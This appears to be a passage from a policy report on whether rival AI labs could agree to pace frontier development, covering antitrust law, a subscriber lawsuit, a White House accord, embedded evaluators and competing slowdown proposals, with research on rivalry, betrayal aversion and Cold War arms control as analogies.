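Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Concern for safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Labs that agreed to improve their products more slowly would have to explain why their case was different.

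Amodei thought the government could mediate between the labs. If it did not, it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane said OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver.

Amodei and Altman were probably talking about different things, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the talks as being about cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down. Such cooperation carries less legal risk. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts pointed to an earlier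 official statement that antitrust law lets companies share information on cybersecurity. Amodei also wanted the labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is much closer to what the law forbids.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs expect a slowdown to make their subscriptions worth less, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages, a court order against the slowdown and permission to represent other subscribers nationwide.

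The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

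The obvious legal defense is that nobody agreed to anything. This gives each company a reason to play down its promises to the others, and it would do so even if the four leaders were close friends. A pact, however, would need those promises to be as clear as possible.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its part to arbitration. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported in October that the subscribers objected. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The class was still only proposed at that point. Most defendants with a possible right to arbitrate would try to use it, so SpaceXAI's attempt doesn't necessarily mean that Musk was deserting his new allies.

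### Washington's answer

On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulations could keep new competitors out. He called this his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian lab Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

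Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was blunter at a hearing on 30 September, saying "No to them colluding any further", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted to make AI companies pay for harm caused by agents they had designed recklessly. This might also slow the labs, since each would have to weigh the cost of damage before building something dangerous, and it wouldn't require them to trust or even speak to one another.

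*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that the companies were still asking, and had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", which was much the same complaint as Ferguson's about barriers to entry. Trump had already rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

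A narrower antitrust exemption had better prospects. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal was already part of the bill. It would protect the kind of warnings members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange, but not an agreement to train models more slowly.

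### What embedded evaluators would verify

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to checking any promise about pace. They would come from outside organizations such as METR and work inside a lab, like the supervisors regulators place in some banks. They would check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

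This would be a considerable advance on the joint tests of 2025, which covered only released models. An outsider can learn very little about a slowdown by testing a finished model. To find out whether a lab has really postponed a training run, somebody has to see what its computers are doing. Finding out whether a new model is helping to build its successor requires seeing what the researchers use it for, and an ordinary employee could often see both.

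Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises OpenAI and Anthropic for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them an employee's full access, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. But the plans and methods a lab most wants to hide from competitors are also good evidence of how fast it is moving.

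METR has already shown that an invited outsider can publish findings inconvenient to the company. It used internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that Anthropic was speeding up, while Anthropic was calling for a slowdown. David Sacks had questioned METR's independence from Anthropic, and the estimate is some evidence against his suspicion.

A pact would also require the evaluators to share their findings with the other labs. Evaluators who found no secret training run at OpenAI would not reassure Amodei if they could tell only OpenAI's board. They could protect trade secrets by confirming only whether a lab had kept to a stated limit. Altman's personal honesty would then matter less, as long as Amodei trusted the evaluators and believed that OpenAI had shown them everything relevant.

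### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Amodei had once refused to work with Brockman, and Musk was still in court against Brockman's company.

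Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that monitoring. Each also promised to have an independent outsider assess these controls and a committee of independent directors oversee them. Zuckerberg, whose company was not a defendant in the subscribers' lawsuit, called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

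The accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described it as corporate "self-policing". None of its four main commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits after meeting very different standards.

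The signatures are still evidence that leaders who dislike each other can accept the same written commitments when a powerful third party wants them to. But each company made promises only about its own conduct, and none would lose much if another failed to keep its promises. By the logic of the trust threshold, the leaders could have signed even if they expected their rivals to cheat.

The dates came later. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA (2026):

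- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies had also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The president's administration would find it awkward to object to meetings he had endorsed, though his signature doesn't exempt them from antitrust law.

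### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from voluntary agreement to legislation. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to block any model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. States could still pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

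The most specific part is the speed limit, which would require a lab that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a reactor. People would have time to study each model before it sped up work on the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that exempts safety work. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose, which suggests he thinks a lab can wait much longer once its rivals have to do the same.

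Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in training and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

A delay like this could be a costly signal, an act that shows good faith because a party planning to cheat would be unwilling to bear the loss. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei regards six weeks as a substantial loss, though smaller-scale work continues and will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. It also points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more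 than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but a competitor can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, WPXI reported. Investors apparently did not think the delay would do serious harm, although index funds were also buying the stock because MSCI was adding it to its indexes.

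OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improved. They also wanted developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does.

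To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the N pieces of a test text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a model gives three successive pieces the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces.

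Labs can split the same text into different pieces, and the split affects a model's perplexity. If one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the figures are hard to compare between labs and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model more capable in other ways. OpenAI has published its own results, which People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes as commercially sensitive, but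 outsiders can't verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

| | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How soon a new model may help build the next, and models whose safety lags behind their capability | How far superintelligence may surpass people |
| Measure | Days of waiting, plus capability thresholds | Perplexity and other evaluations |
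| Enforcer | Government agencies or testers they license, with evaluators inside each lab | Left open |
| Role of law | Congress sets a minimum and states can go further | Common standards, with the government's role left open |
| What a checker must see | How researchers use a new model, and its safety results | A standard perplexity test, and whether the lab can monitor the model |

Amodei's waiting period is easier to measure because it is counted in days. It still requires a judgement about which work counts as safety research, and a lab has a strong incentive to describe useful work that way. OpenAI's limit could cover sources of progress that a waiting period misses, but only if the labs first agreed on a fair test. A law could contain both plans.

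### What the labs had done by early December

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic and OpenAI, without an employee's full access |
| Slowing down alone | Anthropic had delayed its next model; OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September |
| Joint limits on pace | No announced agreement |
| Federal law on pace | Proposed |
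| White House accord | Signed, with its first deadline on 31 December |
| Coordination with China | The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents |

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their work without a pact. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argues that common standards would let a lab be careful without falling behind. The pause is harder to interpret as a signal to rivals because TechCrunch's report, relayed by InfoCom, connects it with a series of security incidents, so OpenAI may have had to stop for its own protection. Anthropic had more choice about its delay, but it also had a commercial interest in protecting its next model from theft.

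Neither delay required much trust in anyone else. If a lab can tolerate losing six weeks to a rival, it can tolerate being wrong about that rival. Amodei thinks a slowdown of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but one that long would require more trust.

### What stood in the way

Antitrust law was a serious obstacle to joint limits, though not to either company delaying on its own. In the earlier example, keeping a working pact was worth 10 to a lab and being the only one to defect was worth 8. If the risk of a lawsuit lowers the pact's value by 3, to 7, the lab does better by staying out even if it is certain that every rival would comply. Congress could remove this problem with an exemption or avoid it by imposing the same limits on everyone.

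That made politics the larger obstacle. Trump opposed a slowdown, Hawley opposed the exemption, and the administration suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Better relations between Altman and Amodei would not have helped much and might have hurt, because officials were already worried about collusion and two chief executives known to be friends would have looked more like a cartel.

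Verification was improving, but too slowly to support a long slowdown. The labs had admitted evaluators for weeks rather than years, and nobody had settled which findings rivals would receive. This obstacle depends partly on trust, since a lab would need less proof from competitors it believed. But Anthropic would be foolish to risk a year's progress on an unverified promise, even from someone it liked.

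Competitors outside the group were also a problem. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases don't prove that Google ignored Hassabis's support for pacing, because Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, and a release reveals little about the next training run. But neither Musk nor Hassabis had announced a delay like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Chinese labs, which Amodei puts six to 12 months behind the American ones, were outside any agreement, and Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei refuses to let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, so China's position limits how long he would accept a slowdown, no matter who ran OpenAI.

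Participants seldom named personal distrust as an obstacle. Altman came closest in the Fortune interview, where he said the leaders "cannot let egos or incentives for profit or anything else get in the way", though ego is not quite the same as expecting a rival to lie. Bloomberg reported that he had also told OpenAI's staff it was unclear whether all the other labs would agree to a pause. OpenAI complained that it did not know its rivals' safety standards, but that complaint was about missing information rather than personal distrust.

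Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a warning that applies to his own company as much as Altman's. The former Anthropic researcher who told Murgia about the fear of "the next guy" was more personal. But all of these people were speaking in public or to a journalist, and a leader who is asking his rivals to cooperate has good reason to be polite about them.

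The leaders' behavior is more informative. Altman adopted Amodei's evaluators on the day Amodei proposed them, and Amodei signed the accord beside Brockman. The two companies then published separate plans on the same day in November. Rivalry could explain this, but so could the lawsuit, because the subscribers' lawyers would have welcomed a joint document as further evidence of collusion. The lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, since the labs had also published their regulatory plans separately in July, before anyone sued them.

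The leaders disagreed publicly about waivers, measurements and the role of Congress. Neither Altman nor Amodei is known to have refused workable terms because of the other, as one of them should have if distrust between them were the main obstacle. One of them might have done so in private.

OpenAI and Anthropic could somewhat reduce their reliance on each other's word by choosing the same external auditor. The accord requires each company to hire one by 31 December, its first deadline, and nothing in it prevents them from sharing.

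## What experiments show about rivalry, betrayal and repaired trust

Psychologists and economists have studied rivalry and broken trust among students, athletes and paid volunteers. Their results give some idea of what a shared past adds to ordinary competition.

### Rivals and competitors

*The Psychology of Rivalry* (Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, 2010) defines a rival as a competitor whom someone especially wants to beat because of their relationship, even when the money and reputation at stake are the same as against anyone else. Two companies can therefore compete for the same customers without being rivals in this sense. Rivalry can also be one-sided.

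They tested this idea in American college basketball. In 2005 they asked student sportswriters to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly their team felt a rivalry with every other team in its league. They used ratings from 362 writers at 71 universities, and players and coaches at 11 of those universities gave very similar answers. About 50% of the variation in the ratings depended on the particular pair of teams. Another 26% arose because some teams, mostly successful ones, attract rivalry from everybody, and less than 5% because some teams feel more rivalry in general.

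Rivalry was strongest between teams that were near each other, had similar standing, and had played each other often with close results. All-time records predicted rivalry better than records from recent seasons.

None of these causes involves a betrayal. OpenAI and Anthropic make similar products, compete for the same researchers and investors, and have each copied the other's successes. Their staff would probably see each other as rivals even if Amodei had never worked for Altman, so some of what looks like the result of a broken partnership may come from several years of close competition.

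Rivalry had only a small effect on the games themselves. Across 563 games, a rise of about 2.3 points on the rivalry scale went with 1.2% fewer points per possession and 4.5% more blocked shots, probably because the players tried harder in defence. Kilduff reports in strategy+business' *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry* that runners were about five seconds per kilometre faster when racing a rival. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018), which combines archival data with a laboratory experiment, found that rivalry also makes people take more risks. Greater effort and risk-taking are both unhelpful if the aim is to slow down.

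Competition can also outlast the reasons for it. In the basketball paper, Kilduff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people randomly assigned to compete kept competing after researchers changed the task so that cooperation served them better. If Congress granted the labs an antitrust exemption to cooperate, they might likewise keep racing for a while out of habit.

### Lying to a rival

A pact depends more on honesty than on effort. *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies testing whether people behave less ethically towards rivals than towards other competitors.

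| People studied | What the researchers counted | Against a rival | Against another competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league | Yellow cards per match | 6.03 | 4.25 |
| The same players | Red cards per match | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 65 students at Ohio State University | Share who lied for a chance of an extra 40 cents | 50.0% | 12.2% |
| 88 adults online, in a negotiation | Share who misled the buyer | 56.4% | 32.7% |
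| 160 adults online, imagining a negotiation with someone they knew | Share who misled the buyer | 46.8% | 24.7% |

The footballers had the most at stake, but they provide the weakest evidence about honesty, partly because a dangerous tackle isn't a lie. The researchers also counted clubs from the same city as rivals, and referees may be stricter in those matches.

The student experiment is closer to the problem of keeping a pact. Each student expected to deal with someone from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, or from one of two other universities, though the partner was really a computer. One option paid the student 80 cents and the partner 40, and the other did the reverse. Only the student knew which was which, and told the partner, truthfully or not, which option was better for the partner. Of the 24 students matched with Michigan, 12 lied, compared with 5 of the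 41 matched with the other universities. These groups are small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Neither dislike of the other university nor the students' view of the tangible stakes between the two universities explained the difference.

The Ohio State students had presumably never met their supposed partners. They had inherited an institutional rivalry that began in the 1890s. If companies work the same way, replacing Altman or Amodei might not end the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

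In the online negotiations, participants sold used equipment and could exaggerate a competing offer of $25,000. Rivalry increased vague kinds of deception, such as hinting at several bidders, from 8% to 28% in the first negotiation study, but it did not significantly increase the number who gave a false figure. This is another reason to write a pact in precise terms.

In the last study, another group imagined negotiating with an acquaintance, and 19.3% of them misled the buyer. That was not significantly below the 24.7% for an ordinary competitor, so competition without rivalry made little difference. People who thought of a rival said that more of their self-worth and status depended on the result, and they cared more about whether they won than about how. They did not report feeling more threatened.

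In the trust model, these findings give a leader a reason to lower p, the estimated chance that the others will cooperate, when one of them is a rival. The leader doesn't have to think the rival is generally dishonest. Altman and Amodei could each be fairly honest with most people but less honest with each other, in which case each would be partly right to distrust the other.

### The cost of being betrayed

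People also seem to dislike being cheated more than losing the same amount by bad luck. Economists call this *betrayal aversion*. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) measured it with 145 people at a Harvard laboratory.

They offered some of the participants a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. Somebody who cares only about the average payoff should take the gamble if the chance of getting $15 is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each participant for the lowest chance they would accept, in one of three versions of the game:

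- If a draw from an urn decided the outcome and nobody else was involved, the average answer was 0.37.
- If the urn also decided what a second, passive person received, the average was 0.32.
- If the second person decided, the average was 0.54. This person could give both of them $15, or take $22 and leave the participant with $8.

The last two versions had identical payoffs, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.54 should reflect how people feel about being betrayed. Pessimism about other people doesn't explain the difference, because participants named the odds they would need, not the odds they expected.

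The mathematics is nearly the same as for the trust threshold. If S is the value of the sure payment, G of the good outcome and B of the bad one, the lowest acceptable chance is

(S − B) / (G − B).

Being betrayed makes B worse, which raises the fraction. If each dollar is treated as equally valuable, the averages imply that B was worth roughly $7.60 when the urn determined the outcome and $4.10 when a person did. Betrayal therefore felt like losing another $3.50, or half the difference between the best and worst payments.

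In the earlier pact example, a lab's best outcome was worth 10 and its worst, c, was worth 0. A betrayal penalty of the same proportion would lower c to −5 and raise the trust threshold from 0.67 to 9/11, or 0.82. A lab would still sign if it thought its only partner had a 0.9 chance of cooperating, but no longer if it thought the chance was 0.75. Executives may feel a betrayal more or less strongly than this.

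Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States for *Betrayal Aversion*, and again found that people generally wanted better odds when another person, rather than chance, decided the outcome. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil, compared with 22 points in the original experiment.

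The original participants were anonymous strangers, so betrayal aversion could make an agreement harder even for two leaders who had never met. A feud might add to this if a leader who believes a rival has already betrayed him dreads a second betrayal more, but Bohnet and Zeckhauser did not test that. Their result also suggests that labs might tolerate some risks to a pact better than others. For example, a 30% chance that a court would strike it down might worry Amodei less than a 30% chance that Altman would cheat, even if Anthropic lost the same amount either way.

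### Recovering from a lie

The most serious charge in the quarrel between Altman and Amodei is dishonesty. Amodei thought Altman had broken a promise to him. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment that separates the effect of a lie from the effect of the loss that comes with it.

Each participant played several rounds of a game with the same partner. The participant started each round with $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner then decided how much to give back. The researchers controlled the partner's moves. The partner gave back nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one.

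Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants received a message in which the partner said he would return a substantial amount. Everyone saw the same selfish behaviour, but only half had been lied to. After the second round, participants received a promise of better behaviour, an apology, both or neither. The apology began, "I really screwed up, I shouldn't have done that."

A run of fair behaviour effectively restored trust among participants who had not been lied to. A promise made their recovery significantly faster, even though it cost the partner nothing. Participants who had been lied to never fully regained trust, even when they received a promise and an apology and then saw consistently fair behaviour. The promise also sped up their recovery less.

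If Amodei is like these participants, years of good conduct by Altman might not fully restore the trust Amodei had when he joined OpenAI. But a pact doesn't require full restoration. Suppose Amodei's estimate of the probability that Altman would cooperate fell from 0.9 to 0.4, and good conduct then raised it to 0.75. That would be enough for a two-person pact with a threshold of 0.67. Wharton Magazine was therefore right that an executive caught in a lie can regain trust, if it meant some of the lost trust.

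The participants could see exactly what their partner had said and what they got back. Altman's case is less clear, because he disputes some of the accusations and the others depend partly on how people interpreted a conversation. Amodei's willingness to sign depends on what he believes happened, but he might change his mind more easily about an ambiguous conversation than about an obvious lie.

Schweitzer and colleagues also describe earlier research in which participants acting as hiring managers watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. When she was accused of incompetence, they trusted her more if she apologized, but when she was accused of dishonesty, they trusted her more if she denied it. An executive accused of lying therefore has a good reason to deny it whether or not he lied, so a rival can learn very little from Altman's statement in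 court that he is honest and trustworthy.

Another cited study found that binding contracts can slow the growth of trust, because people credit the contract for the other side's good behaviour. A strictly verified pact might therefore work for years without improving Amodei's opinion of Altman. That would matter mainly if the pact expired, or if the companies later needed to cooperate on something nobody could check.

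### From volunteers to chief executives

The volunteers in these experiments played for between a few cents and about $20, and some of the negotiations were imaginary. They had no board to persuade, lawyers to warn them or shareholders to sue them. A student risks nothing by lying for 40 cents, but a chief executive could lose his job for lying about a signed agreement.

Larger stakes could also make personal feelings matter less. If breaking a pact would bring a lab billions of dollars, the satisfaction of beating a former colleague might not affect the decision much. But founders who have spent ten years on a company may care more about status than volunteers in an experiment do, and concern for status was part of how rivalry affected behavior in the experiments.

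In 1993 British Airways admitted in a libel case that it had run a "dirty tricks" campaign against its rival Virgin Atlantic, which included telling Virgin's customers that their flights had been cancelled. Boston Scientific overpaid for the medical company Guidant, largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson. Both cases appear in Kilduff and colleagues' basketball paper, and researchers looking for the effects of rivalry would naturally pick striking examples.

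Research on larger numbers of companies suggests incentives can restrain rivals. Companies that meet in many markets sometimes limit their attacks on each other, a pattern known as *mutual forbearance*. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation, not weaker rivalry. OpenAI and Anthropic compete in chatbots, coding tools and government contracts, so each has several ways to punish the other for breaking a pact. But history may still affect who cooperates in the first place. The 2016 paper by Kilduff and colleagues cites research by Gulati, who found that past dealings and trust help predict which organizations form alliances.

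The basketball researchers expected rivalry to have less effect where regulation or scarce resources limit what executives can do. By that reasoning, Musk, who controls SpaceX, is freer to act on a grudge than Altman, who needs outside investors and whose board has already dismissed him once.

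## Personal relationships in Cold War arms control

American and Soviet leaders bargained over weapons that could have destroyed both their countries, so their record shows how people treat a distrusted rival when the stakes are high. They reached agreements under three very different personal relationships. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had just come through the Cuban Missile Crisis, which began with a Soviet deception. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev left much of the bargaining to go-betweens. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to being friends.

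### Kennedy and Khrushchev

Kennedy and Khrushchev met as leaders only once, in Vienna in 1961, and the meeting went badly. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, after Soviet officials had assured Kennedy's government that they were sending only defensive weapons. Kennedy had at least as much reason to accuse Khrushchev of lying as anyone in the AI industry has to accuse a rival of it.

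Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters during the Cuban missile crisis and kept writing to each other privately after Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The treaty left underground tests legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections inside their territory. Each could detect most other tests with its own instruments, so the ban covered roughly what they could check from outside. The letters may have helped each man see that the other wanted to avoid a second crisis. But both had also just seen how close they could come to nuclear war, which would have given almost any two leaders a good reason to make a deal.

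### Nixon and Brezhnev

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, ran a secret back channel that often bypassed the official American negotiators. It let both governments try out concessions without publicity. That is hard for Musk and Altman now that their private messages have appeared in court filings.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, and the interim agreement known as SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither side had to rely much on the other's word, because each could use satellites to count missile silos and watch submarines under construction, and each promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation.

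The agreement worked partly because it limited only what satellites could detect. It did not limit warheads, and both sides kept fitting more onto each missile. A pact that capped the number of chips in a training run might have the same weakness, because a lab could comply and still get more out of each chip.

Satellites did not end the distrust either. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) recounts that Reagan's administration accused Moscow in the 1980s of violating both agreements. Some American officials assumed that the Soviet Union must be cheating, even without direct evidence, and saw apparent compliance as a disguise. The arms control scholar Allan Krass pointed out in 1985 that verification can't build trust among people who reason this way, and will only lead them to demand more of it.

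Distrust would damage an AI pact most if one leader took a clean audit of a rival as evidence of concealment. If Amodei saw a clean report on OpenAI that way, no auditor could reassure him. He doesn't seem to, since he made outside evaluators the first step of his own plan.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks after the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and they returned only in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. That year, Reagan privately described Gorbachev as "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals".

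Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and pledged that neither side would seek military superiority. Two months later Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and the United States rejected the idea. Soon after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, he overruled the General Staff, the Ministry of Defence and the KGB and told his negotiator at a Stockholm conference on conventional forces to accept on-site inspections. At Politburo meetings on the subject, Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the negotiator of treason.

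In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. They got on well, and Reagan later wrote of "a chemistry" between them that was very close to friendship. Despite this rapport, they failed to reach an agreement because Reagan would not give up developing and testing his planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

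In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on one about SDI. He then accepted on-site inspections and proposed to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe. He also gave up 239 new SS-23 missiles, although the Soviet side maintained that their range was only 400 kilometres. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range), and the United States destroyed 846 (677 and 169). The treaty stayed in force until August 2019, long after both men had left office.

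| Leaders | Relationship | Main agreement | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and Khrushchev | One bad meeting and a recent deception, then private letters | Test ban, 1963 | Its own instruments, from outside the other's territory |
| Nixon and Brezhnev | Businesslike, with a back channel between deputies | SALT I, 1972 | Satellites |
| Reagan and Gorbachev | Growing rapport over several meetings | INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors on the other's territory |

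The most intrusive checks came with the warmest relationship. Scholars disagree about whether the friendship made the inspections possible.

### Bonds formed face to face

Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international relations, thinks trust between Reagan and Gorbachev made the INF Treaty possible. In a chapter on the treaty, he and his co-authors reject the common view that verification is a substitute for trust. Letting foreign inspectors into missile factories exposed Gorbachev to spying and to attack by his own hardliners. They argue that he accepted this only because his meetings with Reagan had convinced him that Reagan would not exploit it. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, agrees that the missiles would have stayed in Europe if the two leaders had not come to trust each other.

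Wheeler and colleagues distinguish the belief that another leader means well from the belief that he can deliver what he promises. People often call both trust. By 1987 Gorbachev had reason to doubt that Reagan could deliver. The Republicans had lost the Senate, the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and he had less than two years left in office.

The Americans did not match Gorbachev's concessions, but they did not take advantage of them either. Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, recalled that they followed three rules. They would not try to undermine the Soviet system, they would keep talking about arms despite disputes over other issues, and they would not gloat in public when Moscow made concessions. AI leaders could follow the last rule without signing an agreement, and Amodei came close to doing so in September 2026 when he declined to blame OpenAI alone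 for the attack on Hugging Face.

Documents from 1987 support Wheeler's explanation less than the memoirs do. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev made the strongest case for dropping the link to SDI in a memorandum he wrote the day before the Politburo decided. According to the National Security Archive, Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. He wrote that Reagan was weak and the right was running his administration, so only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. He added that such an initiative would limit the damage to the Soviet Union's image in Europe when it resumed nuclear tests. In the Politburo, Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made much the same argument.

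Gorbachev's memoirs describe his April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz as a milestone. At the time, however, he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", and he accused the Americans of extortion. People who have made peace may remember trusting each other earlier than they did.

Wheeler extended his argument in *Trusting Enemies* (2018). He holds that leaders who meet in person can form a bond so deep that they stop calculating the risk of betrayal, and can then read each other's peaceful signals correctly. They must first be open to the idea that the other side is acting out of fear. Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-4*, admire the research but find these conditions very demanding. Of the book's three cases, only the American-Soviet one ended in both a bond and an agreement. In another, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan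 came to trust each other, but Pakistan's army chief wrecked their peace process by attacking India at Kargil.

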